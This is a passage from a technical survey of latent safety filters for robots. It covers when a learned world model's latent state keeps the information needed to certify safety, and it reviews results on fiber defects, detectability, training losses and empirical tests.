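Trained models can easily have errors that are too large for such a theorem. In *From Points to Sets*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder for a simulated drone that carries a load on a rod through a gate. To allow for sensor error, they checked the barriers for a whole set of possible states instead of a single estimate. The drone and its load got through without a collision in all five trials, compared with one in five when the filter used the single estimate. But the largest model error they measured exceeded the allowance in all three barrier conditions, so the theorem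 gave no guarantee. They attribute the large error mainly to extreme swings of the load.

Checking a set of states also solves a different problem from the one a fiber poses. A better sensor would shrink the set but wouldn't restore information the encoder discards.

### A perfect model that always reads safe

Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, show that the model error can be zero while the real system becomes as unsafe as one likes. With convenient numbers, their example has two variables and the safety score

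$$\frac{dx}{dt} = u, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x - a\,y, \qquad h = 1 - x - 0.5\,y.$$

Here $u$ is the action. The encoder keeps $x$ and drops $y$. For example, $x$ could be the position of a robot's arm and $y$ how far a faulty battery's temperature is above normal. If $a$ is negative, the battery heats faster the hotter it gets.

The latent model $dz/dt = u$ is exact because $y$ never affects $x$. The barrier $\phi = 1 - z$ does not depend on the battery, and it satisfies the barrier condition when the robot does nothing. Suppose $a = -1$ and two runs start at $x = 0$, one with $y = 0$ and the other with $y = 0.1$.

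| Time | Latent state in both runs | Barrier in both runs | True score, $y$ starts at 0 | True score, $y$ starts at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1.73 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −19.17 |

A certificate would need a value at $z = 0$ no higher than any score in the last column, but those scores fall without limit, so no such value exists. A monitor that reads only latent states and actions can't help either, however much memory it has, because its inputs are identical in both runs.

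This doesn't contradict the theorem of Lutkus and colleagues. Every value of $x$ occurs together with some value of $y$ that makes the state unsafe, so no latent value meets the theorem's second condition. An engineer who checked only the model error would not notice that this condition fails.

Three properties of the hidden variable together rule out a certificate:

1. It never affects the latent state.
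2. It is unstable, so small differences grow.
3. The safety score falls without limit as it grows.

To show that the third property is necessary, Mootz and colleagues replace $y$ in the score with $\tanh(y)$, which never exceeds 1. The score becomes $h = 1 - x - 0.5\tanh(y)$, so the hidden variable can lower it by at most 0.5. The function $\phi(z) = 0.5 - z$ is then a certificate. A controller that keeps $x$ at or below 0.5 is safe for any value of $y$, although $y$ is still hidden and unstable. However, the robot can't use positions between 0.5 and 1, which are safe when $y$ is zero.

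Changing the scale of the score can remove the third property without producing a useful certificate. For example, if we cut the original score off at −1, the constant $\phi = -1$ is technically a certificate, but it never certifies any state as safe. The version with $\tanh(y)$, by contrast, changes which states are unsafe, so that some fibers contain only safe ones. For a yes-or-no predicate, the practical question is therefore whether any certificate is ever positive.

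Without the first property, the hidden variable affects how the latent state moves. If $dx/dt = u + c\,y$ for some small number $c$, a monitor could calculate $y$ as $(dx/dt - u)/c$. But this divides any measurement error by $c$, so if $c = 0.01$, an error of 0.02 in the measured velocity becomes an error of 2 in $y$.

### The fiber defect

Without the second property, the hidden variable $y$ settles to a fixed value. Mootz and colleagues hold $x$ at 0.5 and start $y$ anywhere between −0.5 and 0.8. If $a$ is positive, $y$ moves towards $0.5/a$.

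| Rate of decay $a$ | Upper limit of $y$ | Barrier | Lower limit of the true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | −2 |
| 0 or less | None | 0.5 | None |

The barrier reads 0.5 in every row, and the latent model is exact in every row. To measure what the barrier misses, Mootz and colleagues choose a reference state $s_z$ in each fiber and define the fiber defect as

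$$D(z) = \sup_{s}\,\big[h(s_z) - h(s)\big],$$

where $s$ ranges over the reachable states in the fiber. The defect is the most by which the true score can be below the score of the reference state. If the reference has $y = 0$, the defect in the first row is $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$. For the two cars it is zero.

The proof of the transfer bound takes only a few steps. Suppose the barrier doesn't overstate the score of the reference state, so $\phi(z) \le h(s_z)$. By the definition of the defect, the true score is at least $h(s_z) - D(z)$, and therefore at least $\phi(z) - D(z)$. The result of Lutkus and colleagues says that $\phi$ never falls below $-L\eta/k$ if it starts above that level. So at all later times

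$$h(s_t) \ge -\Big(\frac{L\eta}{k} + \bar D\Big),$$

where $\bar D$ is the largest defect of any reachable fiber.

The right-hand side is negative unless both margins are zero, so this bound limits how unsafe the system can become but doesn't guarantee that it stays safe. To keep the system safe, the controller has to keep $\phi$ higher. With a defect of 0.4 and an exact model, it must keep $\phi$ at or above 0.4, which here means keeping $x$ at or below 0.6. The engineer also has to check that the controller can satisfy the barrier condition at the new limit, because a robot that can brake in time for one limit may not be able to for a stricter one.

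Calculating the defect exactly would require searching every reachable fiber. For hidden variables that decay, Mootz and colleagues give an upper bound that is easier to calculate. If the variables start within a distance $V_0$ of zero, decay at rate $a$ and receive a push of at most $\kappa$ from the rest of the system, they stay within $V_0 + \kappa/a$ of zero. Two states in one fiber are then at most twice that far apart. In the example with $a = 0.8$, this gives a defect of at most 1.425, more than three times the actual 0.4. An engineer who used the bound would conclude that the barrier's reading of 0.5 does not guarantee safety.

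### Which hidden variables are harmless

For linear systems, Mootz and colleagues find exactly which encoders permit a guarantee. The true state follows $ds/dt = As + Bu$ and the latent state is $z = Cs$. A hidden mode is a direction in which the true state can change without ever affecting the latent state.

Suppose two true states differ only in a hidden mode. Because they have the same latent state, the controller takes the same actions in both, and the effect of those actions cancels when we subtract one state from the other. The difference $d$ therefore follows $dd/dt = Ad$, whatever the controller does. The two states converge if $d$ shrinks, but if $d$ grows and the safety score depends on it, one of them eventually has a much lower score than we could predict from the latent state.

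A guarantee requires the safety-relevant part of the state to be *detectable*, meaning that any hidden mode that affects the safety score must decay. If this condition holds, every barrier that satisfies the assumptions of the transfer bound carries over to the real system with a finite margin. Otherwise, no continuous certificate exists. The theorem assumes that the visible part of the state stays bounded and that no hidden mode lies exactly on the border between growth and decay. The result that no certificate exists also requires the set of initial states to contain a small ball around a state whose score doesn't rise without limit.

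This form of detectability is easier to satisfy than the functional observability used for the vehicle's position and velocity, because it lets hidden quantities affect safety as long as their effect fades. It is also easier to satisfy than ordinary detectability, which requires every hidden mode to decay. A hidden odometer that counts up forever would fail that requirement, but that doesn't matter if safety doesn't depend on mileage. An engineer who knows the matrices and the safety score can check the condition before designing a controller. Giving the controller a memory of past latent states doesn't change the result, because those are also the same for both true states.

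A vehicle whose speed is measured but whose position is not is a borderline case. The difference in position between two vehicles with the same speed stays constant, so the theorem doesn't apply. But a vehicle that keeps moving eventually gets arbitrarily far from where it started, so if the edge is ahead, no certificate based on speed alone can exist.

Kim and colleagues' cooking robot shows why a finite defect may still be too large. Wax on a hotplate can't get hotter than the plate, so its hidden temperature has a limit, but that limit doesn't guarantee safety if it is above 72 °C. In 20 trials, a safety filter with an infrared camera always lifted the pan in time. A filter with only an ordinary camera failed 85 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues' measure of how much an image reveals about present overheating can identify such a problem, but it can't show whether the missing quantity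 will grow or fade.

### Evidence from a cart and a pole

Mootz and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated cart that balances a pole on a 4-metre track. The safety score is 1 at the centre of the track and 0 at either end. They first used an encoder that keeps the pole's angle and angular velocity and drops everything about the cart. Without friction, the pole's motion depends only on those two numbers and the force applied to the cart, so the latent state contains everything a controller needs to balance the pole.

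In two runs, the pole started at the same slight tilt. One cart started at rest in the centre of the track, and the other started 1.5 metres from the centre, moving outwards at 0.5 metres per second. The latent histories were identical and showed no model error. The carts left the track at opposite ends, after 9.0 and 1.8 seconds respectively.

The team chose that encoder because it would fail. To see what kind of encoder training produces, they also trained 60 small neural networks that compress the four numbers of the true state into two. All the networks learned to predict the latent state's motion and to imitate an expert controller. Half also had a loss for reading out the cart's position from the latent state, and each of these was paired with a network that had the same random seed but lacked that loss.

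| Measure | Without the position loss | With the position loss |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in reading out cart position | 0.139 m | 0.006 m |
| Error in imitating the expert, in N² | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average latent-model error | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Median estimated fiber defect | 0.803 | 0.032 |

A defect of 0.803 is most of the way from the centre of the track to its end. In the worst cases, a cart near the centre and one about 1.5 metres away had almost the same latent state. The defects of the two kinds of network didn't overlap in range, but their latent-model errors did, running from 0.23 to 2.27 for one kind and from 0.38 to 3.49 for the other. The networks with the smaller defects had slightly higher model errors on average, so someone who picked an encoder by its prediction error could easily pick one with a larger defect.

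The team then checked whether the barrier ever exceeded the sum of the two estimated margins. It did for 29 of the 30 networks with the position loss, and for none of the 29 valid networks without it. The count for networks with the position loss depends on the chosen barrier rate $k$. It was 3 for $k = 1$ and 30 for $k = 8$, because a higher rate makes the model-error margin smaller. The count for networks without the position loss was zero at every rate they tried.

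These results are about what can be guaranteed. Most of the networks without a guarantee were still safe in tests, where 59 of the 60 networks kept the cart on the track. The other network was trained without the position loss, and in one of its runs the cart reached the end of the track while the barrier's value was still 0.26.

Mootz and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their results. Their encoders received the true state as input, which a robot with cameras doesn't have, and each latent state had only two numbers. They estimated the defects from samples, so the estimates could be too high or too low, and even the good networks have no certificate. They didn't build a safety filter in any experiment. Their theory also assumes an encoder without memory, so it doesn't cover the recurrent models used in many safety filters.

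### Hidden obstacles and guarantees on average

An encoder trained on images can leave a safety-relevant object almost entirely out of its latent state. In their later study of how conservative filters are, Mootz and colleagues trained a world model on a simulated maze in which a randomly placed block could obstruct a ball. They compared 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action led to a collision in one scene and not in the other. The camera image showed the block, but the latent states within a pair were typically only about 0.001 per cent as far apart as those from different pairs. A filter that used this latent state refused the action in both scenes in 484 pairs and allowed it in both in the other 116.

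Because the block stays still and has a limited number of possible positions, a cautious certificate could still exist in principle, but it would have to account for every position the block could be in. For a yes-or-no safety label, the fiber defect reaches its maximum once any fiber contains both a safe and an unsafe state. It then can't rank encoders, so this study instead counts how often safe and unsafe cases overlap.

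Conformal calibration also gives a weaker guarantee that works with any latent state. Engineers collect dangerous actions that were not used to train the classifier, give each a danger score and set the filter's threshold low enough to catch nearly all of them. Mootz and colleagues used 598 such actions and set the filter to refuse any action that scored at or above the 11th-lowest score. If new dangerous actions come from the same distribution, the probability that the filter allows one is at most 2 per cent.

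This bound is an average over all dangerous actions. The filter without information about the block allowed 1.8 per cent of them overall, but 15.3 per cent of those that were dangerous because of the block. It met the overall target because most dangers came from the walls, whose risk the filter could estimate from the ball's position and speed. It also refused 30 per cent of safe actions. The calibration actions were random, so the bound doesn't automatically apply to a planner that chooses actions to reach a goal.

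### Comparing predictions with observations

An engineer might reply that a robot can check its latent model after each action by comparing the latent state the model predicted with the one the encoder infers from the new observation. If they differ, the filter should become more cautious.

Cao and Bansal (2026) built such a filter in *When World Models Lie*. It records the distance between the predicted and inferred latent states at each step and uses recent distances to set a radius around the next prediction. The radius grows with these distances, up to a fixed limit. The filter then searches within the radius for the latent state with the lowest safety value and intervenes if that value is too low.

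In one test, a simulated car entered a slippery zone that increased its speed by half. The world model had never been trained on such a zone. The distance between predicted and inferred latent states rose sharply when the car entered, and the filter steered the car away from an obstacle that it hit under other filters. One of those filters relied on an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions should disagree in unfamiliar situations, but here the predictions agreed and were all wrong. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) identifies a likely reason in a widely used type of world model. Such a model's long predictions tend to drift towards latent states that are common in the training data, where disagreement shrinks even as the predictions get further from reality.

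Cao and Bansal also replayed recorded throws on a real robot arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the robot's observations were ten steps out of date, the best of the other filters rescued half as many failing throws as theirs. In simulation, when they deliberately added errors to a task with a vase, the ensemble filter had fewer accidents than theirs, but it often stalled and left the task unfinished.

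The method's theorem limits how often the real error in the latent state can exceed the radius, assuming that new runs resemble the calibration runs. It does not limit safety violations. With the settings for the simulated arm, the error exceeds the radius in at most 47 per cent of the steps in a 100-step run, with a probability of at least 95 per cent. For very long runs, this limit approaches 30 per cent. Cao and Bansal say that the method reacts to errors and provides no formal safety guarantee.

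Whether such a monitor helps depends on when the missing information affects the inferred latent state.

| Case | When predicted and inferred latents differ |
|---|---|
| Car in a slippery zone | While the car can still steer away |
| Opaque bottle, latent "spilled or not" | Only after the spill |
| Cart and pole, latent without the cart | Never |

For the bottle, the monitor registers a large error when "not spilled" becomes "spilled", which is too late to prevent the first spill but may prevent a second. For the cart, the prediction is correct at every step until the cart runs off the track. Because the radius shrinks when errors are small, the monitor would make the filter less cautious as the danger grew.

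Partly hidden variables fall between these cases. In the two-variable system with $a = -1$, suppose the hidden variable $y$ affects the latent state with strength $c = 0.01$. When the second run becomes unsafe, $y$ is about 2, so it has changed the latent state's velocity by only about 0.02. A monitor can warn in time only if its ordinary errors are smaller than that. Mootz and colleagues say it is still an open question how well recovery works with noisy data as this leakage gets weaker.

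The impossibility result applies only to monitors that depend on the latent state, so a separate monitor that uses the camera image could still detect a cart near the end of its track or a block in a ball's path.

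## Which training objectives keep the information a predicate will need

Training pushes an encoder to keep information that lowers its loss, and most world models' losses don't involve a safety predicate. Whether the latent state can predict violations therefore depends on how much the relevant information helps with another goal, such as reproducing an image. For the opaque bottle, we can work out the smallest latent state that would meet each common goal exactly.

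| Training goal | Smallest latent state that meets it |
|---|---|
| Reconstruct the current camera image | Spilled or not |
| Predict the next observation after every action | Spilled or not, and the evidence about the contents and the scale |
| Predict the next latent state | A constant |
| Predict the reward for moving the arm to a target | The arm's position |
| Reconstruct the robot's actions | The arm's position, if each action moves it differently |
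| Predict whether liquid has spilled now | Spilled or not |
| Predict whether the next action will cause a spill | Spilled or not, and the risk of a tilt |

Only predicting the next observation and predicting the next spill force the encoder to keep any evidence from the scale.

### Predicting observations, latent states and rewards

*Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) restates the training objectives of about twenty reinforcement-learning methods as exact conditions on the latent state and shows which conditions imply others.

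Predicting observations gives the strongest guarantee. If the latent state predicts the next observation exactly and the encoder updates it recursively, as in the alternative conditions for an information state, then for any fixed list of actions

$$P(o_{t+1}, \dots, o_{t+n} \mid h_t, \mathrm{do}(a)) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} P(o_{t+k} \mid z_{t+k-1}, a_{t+k-1}).$$

Each latent state on the right is determined by $z_t$ and the actions and observations after time $t$, so $z_t$ gives the joint probabilities of all future observations. If the camera always shows whether the predicate holds, as it does for a spill, the latent state is predictively sufficient, even for policies that react to what the robot observes. If the camera can't show whether the predicate holds, as with hot wax, the latent state isn't guaranteed to be sufficient.

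Reconstructing the current observation is a much weaker goal. It is enough when the sensors show the entire true state. Ni and colleagues show that in this case it implies all their other conditions. Otherwise, a latent state can reproduce a picture of a closed bottle without containing the scale reading from two steps ago.

Training a latent state to predict its own next value doesn't guarantee that it keeps the information a predicate needs, because a constant latent state predicts itself perfectly. In the bottle example, the latent state "spilled or not" can't fully predict its next value, because the risk that a tilt causes a spill depends on a scale reading it doesn't contain. Adding the evidence about the contents would fix this. Dropping "spilled" would also fix it, but the latent state would then no longer record whether the bottle has spilled.

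Next-latent prediction alone can let the encoder discard information about the predicate, so training needs a second loss. If the latent state must also predict the safety label after each action, the encoder has to keep whatever predicts the label one step ahead, then whatever predicts that information, and so on. Predicting the next latent state and predicting the safety label are the two conditions for an information state, with the label as the reward. In theory, a latent state that meets both conditions contains the information needed to forecast violations.

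Many methods measure error as the squared distance between the predicted and actual latent states, which weakens the guarantee. Ni and colleagues show that in a random environment this objective targets only the average next latent state. Suppose that after one history a pan will certainly be at 70 °C at the next step, while after another it will be at 60 °C or 80 °C with equal probability. The average is 70 °C in both cases, so an encoder can merge the two histories without increasing the error in the average, even though the risk of passing 72 °C is 0 after the first history and 0.5 after the second.

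The squared error also includes the random variation of the next latent state. Better predictions can't reduce this part of the error, but an encoder can remove it by discarding whatever is unpredictable, and a spill with probability 0.72 is fairly unpredictable. A common remedy is a stop-gradient, which treats the next latent state as a fixed target so that training can't lower the loss by changing the target directly. Ni and colleagues prove for a simple linear model that an encoder trained this way keeps as many independent dimensions as it had at the start, but their proof doesn't establish what information those dimensions contain. In simulated running and walking tasks, networks trained without the stop-gradient lost many of their 50 dimensions and received less reward.

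An encoder trained to predict rewards keeps only what affects the reward, as the robot that ignored the heating wax showed. Many agents don't predict each reward and train their encoders only through a value function, which gives the best total reward achievable after each action. Suppose driving over an edge gives a reward of −1, and two vehicles with working brakes are two and three cells from it. Both can make any next move and still stop in time, so their values are the same and the encoder can merge the two states. But the plan "go, go" sends the closer vehicle over the edge, while the other vehicle ends one cell short of it.

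Next-latent prediction distinguishes these vehicles because "go" takes the first to the last cell, where another "go" would be fatal, and the second only to where the first one started. Ni and colleagues prove more generally that if a latent state gives the right action values and predicts the next latent state, it also predicts the reward, because the reward equals the value of an action minus the discounted best value afterwards. An agent that already learns a value function for violations might therefore need only one extra loss, for predicting the next latent state.

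No single objective worked best in all of the same paper's experiments. When the team added 16 to 256 random numbers to each observation, agents trained to predict observations deteriorated much faster than those trained to predict latent states. In 20 small grid worlds with clean observations, a limited view and a reward only for finishing the task, predicting observations worked better. These scores measure reward. Choosing an objective for safety is harder, because random flicker on a screen and a person stepping in front of the robot can both be difficult to predict.

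### Losing the unstable part of the state

Developers usually prevent a constant latent state by adding a loss term that forces latent states to spread out. One version, SIGReg, projects a batch of latent states onto random directions and penalises any projection that doesn't look like a standard bell curve. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) proves that an encoder can minimise both this term and the next-latent error while discarding every unstable direction of the true state. A direction is unstable if a small deviation along it doesn't die out by itself.

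A system with two variables is enough to show how. Let

$$u_{t+1} = 1.25\,u_t + a_t, \qquad v_{t+1} = 0.85\,v_t + 0.6\,a_t.$$

Without any action, $u$ grows by a quarter at each step and $v$ shrinks. If an encoder keeps $v$ and drops $u$, the latent model is exact, because the next value of $v$ depends only on $v$ and the action. If $v$ is also normally distributed in the data, rescaling it gives the distribution that SIGReg targets, and both losses are as low as they can be. But $u$ can grow past any safety limit without changing the latent state, like the hidden battery temperature in the earlier example.

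The general construction puts all unstable directions in one block of coordinates and gives the encoder only the other block. This encoder violates the detectability condition for hidden modes, so no controller that uses only its latent states can stabilise the system.

An encoder that kept $u$ and dropped $v$ could score equally well on both losses, so the theorem shows only that the loss permits the bad outcome. Toso and colleagues also trained encoders on a rotated version of this system. The starting values typically varied by 0.3 along the stable direction and by only 0.01 along the unstable one, and each run lasted five steps. They chose these numbers because people who collect data near an unstable equilibrium try to avoid failures, so they record few large deviations. With a one-dimensional latent state, the encoder learned a direction far from the unstable one, and the controller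 built on it failed.

### Reconstructing actions

To fix this, they train a second network to reconstruct all $H$ actions the robot took over a stretch of $H$ steps from the latent states at the start and end. The second network couldn't do this if the encoder dropped everything that the actions had changed.

For linear systems, the argument is short. Let $z = Fs$, and write the state after $H$ steps as $A^H s_t + C_H\,\mathbf{a}$, where $\mathbf{a}$ lists the actions and the matrix $C_H$ describes their combined effect. The final latent state is

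$$z_{t+H} = F A^H s_t + F C_H\,\mathbf{a}.$$

For a given starting state, only the last term changes with the actions. If the data contain a rich enough range of actions and the second network recovers them all exactly, two different lists of actions can't give the same value of $F C_H\,\mathbf{a}$. So $F C_H\,\mathbf{q} = 0$ only when $\mathbf{q} = 0$. Let $d = C_H\,\mathbf{q}$ be any change in the state that actions can produce within $H$ steps. If the encoder discarded $d$, then $Fd = F C_H\,\mathbf{q}$ would be zero, so $\mathbf{q}$ would be zero, and therefore $d$ would be too. The encoder therefore keeps every direction that the actions can reach in $H$ steps.

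In the example with $u$ and $v$, the theorem doesn't rule out the encoder that dropped $u$, because that encoder can still recover a single action exactly, as $(v_{t+1} - 0.85\,v_t)/0.6$. One action always moves $u$ and $v$ together, so $v$ alone reveals it. With two actions the theorem would rule out this encoder, but the assumption of exact reconstruction fails because one latent number can't determine two arbitrary actions. In a linear system with a single actuator, the theorem protects the unstable directions only if the latent state has at least as many dimensions as the subspace the actuator can reach. A latent state that large doesn't compress the part of the state that the actuator controls.

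Toso and colleagues don't require exact reconstruction in practice, and a second theorem suggests why approximate reconstruction can still help. Under further assumptions, the directions in which actions have the largest effect approach the unstable directions as $H$ grows. In the example, a push of size 1 at the first of ten steps changes the final $u$ by about 7.5 and the final $v$ by about 0.14, so including $u$ in the latent state makes early pushes much easier to recover.

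The team tested the loss on three simulated tasks, with ten trials for each model. On CartPole, they computed a linear feedback controller from each model's behaviour near the upright position. Controllers from models trained on next-latent prediction and SIGReg never succeeded, keeping the system near upright for 20 to 25 per cent of the time, while those computed with action reconstruction always succeeded. On the two-legged Walker2D, a planner covered 14.4 metres on average using the true simulator, 9.2 using the model with action reconstruction, and 0.1 and 0.7 using the two models with SIGReg. On PointMaze, which has no unstable dynamics, the differences were small and inconsistent in direction.

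These effects are large, but they don't show that the failed models had lost information about the pole. A planner that searched over sampled action sequences balanced the pole in every trial using the same SIGReg models. The encoders also received the exact positions and velocities of the cart and pole along with the images, so the information was easy to keep. The SIGReg models clearly lacked a good local model of the motion near upright. When the team removed the position and velocity inputs from several models built on a pretrained image encoder, every controller failed. The paper reports results from one random seed.

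For safety, the bigger limitation is that the loss gives an encoder no direct reason to keep information about things the robot can't change. A bottle that is already full, a wall or a person across the room may matter a great deal for the next violation without affecting the recorded motor actions. Reconstructing several actions from the two endpoints does require more information than reconstructing one. In the earlier example of an arm and a faulty battery, the arm's start and end positions show how far it moved in total, and the battery's temperature helps show whether it moved early or late.

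### Anchoring the latent state to the robot's body

*Back to Parsimonious Latents* (Fu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) starts from a definition very close to predictive sufficiency. The latent state must give the same probabilities as the full history for the robot's present state and, under any action sequence, for a later state. However, the robot's state here includes only proprioception, measurements of its own body such as joint angles and gripper position. The definition therefore suits a rule about the gripper's height but not one about liquid on the table. It also treats each future time separately, so it doesn't determine the joint probabilities across times that may be needed to calculate the risk of a whole plan.

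The TC-WM model compresses the output of a pretrained image network into a small latent state. One loss ties part of this state to the current proprioceptive measurements, another makes it predict the next ones, and a third makes it reconstruct the image network's output. The reconstruction loss is the one that could preserve information about objects the robot hasn't touched.

On a simulated task in which an arm lifts an object, removing the two proprioceptive losses lowered the success rate but left the quality of the predicted images mostly unchanged. Removing the reconstruction loss reduced both the most. The error in predicting the next latent state was still low in that case, because the latent state had collapsed and was therefore easy to predict, so choosing a model by that error alone would have selected the worst one.

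Linear probes recovered the state of the arm and objects better from TC-WM than from the competing models, and its plans succeeded more often on all three object-handling tasks. These results are encouraging for predicates about objects, although the definition doesn't guarantee them. On visually complex tasks, other models reproduced the images better, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the compression can discard fine detail, which would include a few spilled grains of rice.

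### Three places to use safety labels

The obvious alternative is to train on the safety labels themselves. Mootz and colleagues compared three ways of doing so in their maze with a randomly placed block:

1. The world model trains without labels, and a classifier learns to predict danger from its latent state.
2. The world model trains with an extra loss for predicting the label, so the planner and the filter share a latent state that both goals have shaped.
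3. The world model stays as it is, and a separate encoder for the filter trains on safety information alone.

The planner is the same in all three cases and uses the original world model. An action consists of five pushes on a ball, and the backup is to brake. An action is labelled dangerous if the ball touches a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterwards. The data came from 3,000 runs of 60 random actions each, and about 17 per cent of the actions were dangerous. All the encoders received two successive camera images and the ball's position and velocity. The block appeared only in the images.

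To compare the latent states before building any filter, the team needed a measure it could compute from recorded data. Two recorded steps almost never have exactly the same latent state, so the team divided the latent states into 100 groups of similar ones and the actions into nine groups. Each pairing of a state group with an action group is a cell. The *overlap* is the share of all safe steps that lie in a cell with at least one dangerous step.

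Suppose there are three cells with the following contents.

| Cell | Safe steps | Dangerous steps |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 20 | 9 |

A filter that makes one decision per cell and lets no dangerous step through has to refuse cells B and C, and with them 50 of the 100 safe steps. The overlap is 0.5. The general proof is the same count. Let cell $j$ contain $a_j$ safe and $b_j$ dangerous steps. Refusing every dangerous step means refusing every cell with $b_j \ge 1$, so the share of safe steps refused is at least

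$$D_0 = \frac{\sum_{j:\, b_j \ge 1} a_j}{\sum_j a_j}.$$

A filter that refuses exactly those cells reaches this minimum.

The overlap measure is sensitive to rare dangers. If a filter were allowed to miss the single dangerous step in cell B, it would refuse only 20 safe steps instead of 50. Overlap also depends on cell size, because smaller cells mix fewer steps, and if every step had its own cell, the overlap would be zero. A trained classifier can make different decisions within a cell, so the bound doesn't apply to the filters the team eventually ran. Overlap is useful for comparing latent states at one resolution, but a high value doesn't prove that an encoder has lost information, since a cell may group steps that differ in a small but readable way.

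### What the labels preserved

For the real filters, the team trained the same small classifier on each latent state and calibrated it to the 2 per cent limit described earlier. They also ran each filter on the 600 scene pairs that differ only in the block's position. A filter separates a pair if it rejects the action in the dangerous scene and allows it in the safe one.

| Measure | Planner latent | Jointly trained latent | Separate safety latent |
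|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Dangers caused by the block allowed | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Scene pairs separated | 0% | 10% | 86% |

The separate encoder does much better on every measure except the overall share of dangerous actions allowed, which the calibration keeps nearly equal. The overlap changed with the number of groups the latent states were divided into, but it was always lowest for the separate encoder. With 200 groups instead of 100, the overlap fell to about 0.85 for the planner latent, 0.8 for the jointly trained latent and 0.37 for the separate encoder's safety latent.

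The refusal rates depend partly on how easily the classifier can use its input, as well as on the information the input contains. When the team gave the classifier the full true state, including the block's position, it refused 25.9 per cent of safe actions, more than with the safety latent. No latent state can contain more information than the true state, so the safety latent must have been easier for the classifier to use. Similarly, a classifier given only the ball's position and velocity refused 55.6 per cent, compared with 30.2 per cent for one given the planner latent, although the planner latent also contains almost no information about the block. The scene pairs are better evidence of what each encoder kept, because only the block differs within a pair.

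The team then let the planner steer the ball to random goals. Without a filter, the ball reached 72 per cent of the goals that the block didn't cut off, but 37 per cent of all runs ended against a wall and 11 per cent against the block. With a filter that used the safety latent, it still reached 72 per cent, and those collisions fell to 6 and 1 per cent. With the planner latent and the jointly trained latent, it reached only 39 and 32 per cent. An operator who cares only about collisions might prefer those two filters, because at most 1 per cent of their runs hit a wall, but they often prevented collisions by stopping the ball for good.

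### Why the planner's encoder lost the block

The world model in this experiment trained on next-latent prediction and the action-reconstruction loss of Toso and colleagues, but it still dropped an obstacle, a block that was plainly visible in the images. Mootz and colleagues don't explain why, but the theory suggests a reason. The pushes move the ball but never the block, so the block isn't in any direction that the actions can reach. The encoder received the ball's position and velocity directly, and the pushes can usually be inferred from these. Because the block stays still during a run, keeping it would not have made the next latent state harder to predict, but dropping it barely raised the training loss.

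A model that represents the block can predict the ball's motion better only when the ball hits the block. The gain is small if random pushes rarely cause such collisions. The published error rates imply that the block caused at most roughly one in eight of the dangerous actions, or about 2 per cent of all recorded actions.

This explanation fits the planner latent well, but not the jointly trained one. The label loss in joint training rewarded keeping information about the block, since the two scenes in each pair have different labels for the same action. A latent state that met the two information-state conditions exactly would have separated all 600 pairs, but the jointly trained one separated only 10 per cent of them. The rarity of block collisions may have contributed, but the separate encoder learned from the same recordings and kept the information about the block.

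The comparison leaves several other explanations open. The separate encoder was a different kind of network, with 20 latent numbers instead of 192, and it learned to predict how long the ball would take to brake. Any of these differences could have helped, as could the absence of competing losses. The planner latent and the jointly trained latent each came from a single training run. Training the separate network's architecture on the world model's losses would help isolate the cause. To test the explanation about actions, one could let the ball push the block and check whether the planner's encoder starts to keep information about the block.

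The separate encoder's success is also specific to its labels, which cover one action followed by braking. Those labels suit this filter, and they match the weaker requirement of any next action followed by a fixed backup. But they don't train the encoder to keep information about a block that the ball can't reach within one action and a stop, and a forecast for ten more actions may depend on that block. The evidence also comes from one maze, with one world model and a camera that could see the obstacle.

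### Predicting future safety directly

Labels can cover safety further ahead if the predictor is trained to predict directly whether the system will be safe in $k$ steps. *How safe am I given what I see?* (Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin, 2024) studies this for vehicles that steer from images. A *monolithic* predictor estimates the chance of being safe later directly from the images or their latent states. A *composite* predictor first forecasts the later latent states or images and then classifies them as safe or unsafe, as most latent safety filters do.

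The preprint of *How Safe Am I Given What I See?* (2023) reports that composite predictors deteriorated faster than monolithic ones as the prediction horizon grew. The team had expected monolithic predictors to do well over short horizons and worse over long ones, because they don't learn how the system moves. Predictors that used latent states did better than those that used images, which the team attributes partly to an encoder trained with safety information.

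An extended study, *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025), found instead that composite predictors performed better and monolithic ones deteriorated faster. Both the original and the extended study attribute the weaker predictor's results to the difficulty of learning coherent latent dynamics over long periods. That explanation is natural for a composite predictor, whose errors accumulate with each forecast step, but less obvious for a monolithic one, which never has to produce the intermediate states. Because the explanation fits either outcome, it does little to help an engineer choose a design, and she would have to compare the two on her own system at the horizon she needs.

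The monolithic approach has the advantage that its loss directly rewards keeping any information that affects safety $k$ steps later, including information about things the robot cannot influence or the next image does not show. However, the labels record only what happened under the vehicle's own controller, so a filter that compares actions would also need recordings of alternative actions and a predictor that takes actions as input.

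## Testing whether a trained latent state is sufficient

An engineer who has trained an encoder still has to find out what it kept. Four tests can help, and each can reveal losses that the ones before it miss:

1. A *present-value probe* predicts the current value of the safety predicate from the latent state.
2. A *forecast probe* predicts its values over the next $n$ steps from the latent state and the planned actions.
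3. A *history test* measures how much that forecast improves when the predictor also receives past observations.
4. A *pair search* is a hunt for two histories that share a latent state but carry different risks under the same actions.

The opaque bottle example shows how much the results can differ. The latent state is again "spilled or not", and the robot weighs each bottle once. In one set of recordings, the operator tilts the bottle only after a light reading. In the other, a coin toss determines whether the bottle is tilted.

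| Test | Operator tilts only after "light" | Coin toss decides |
|---|---|---|
| Present-value probe | No errors | No errors |
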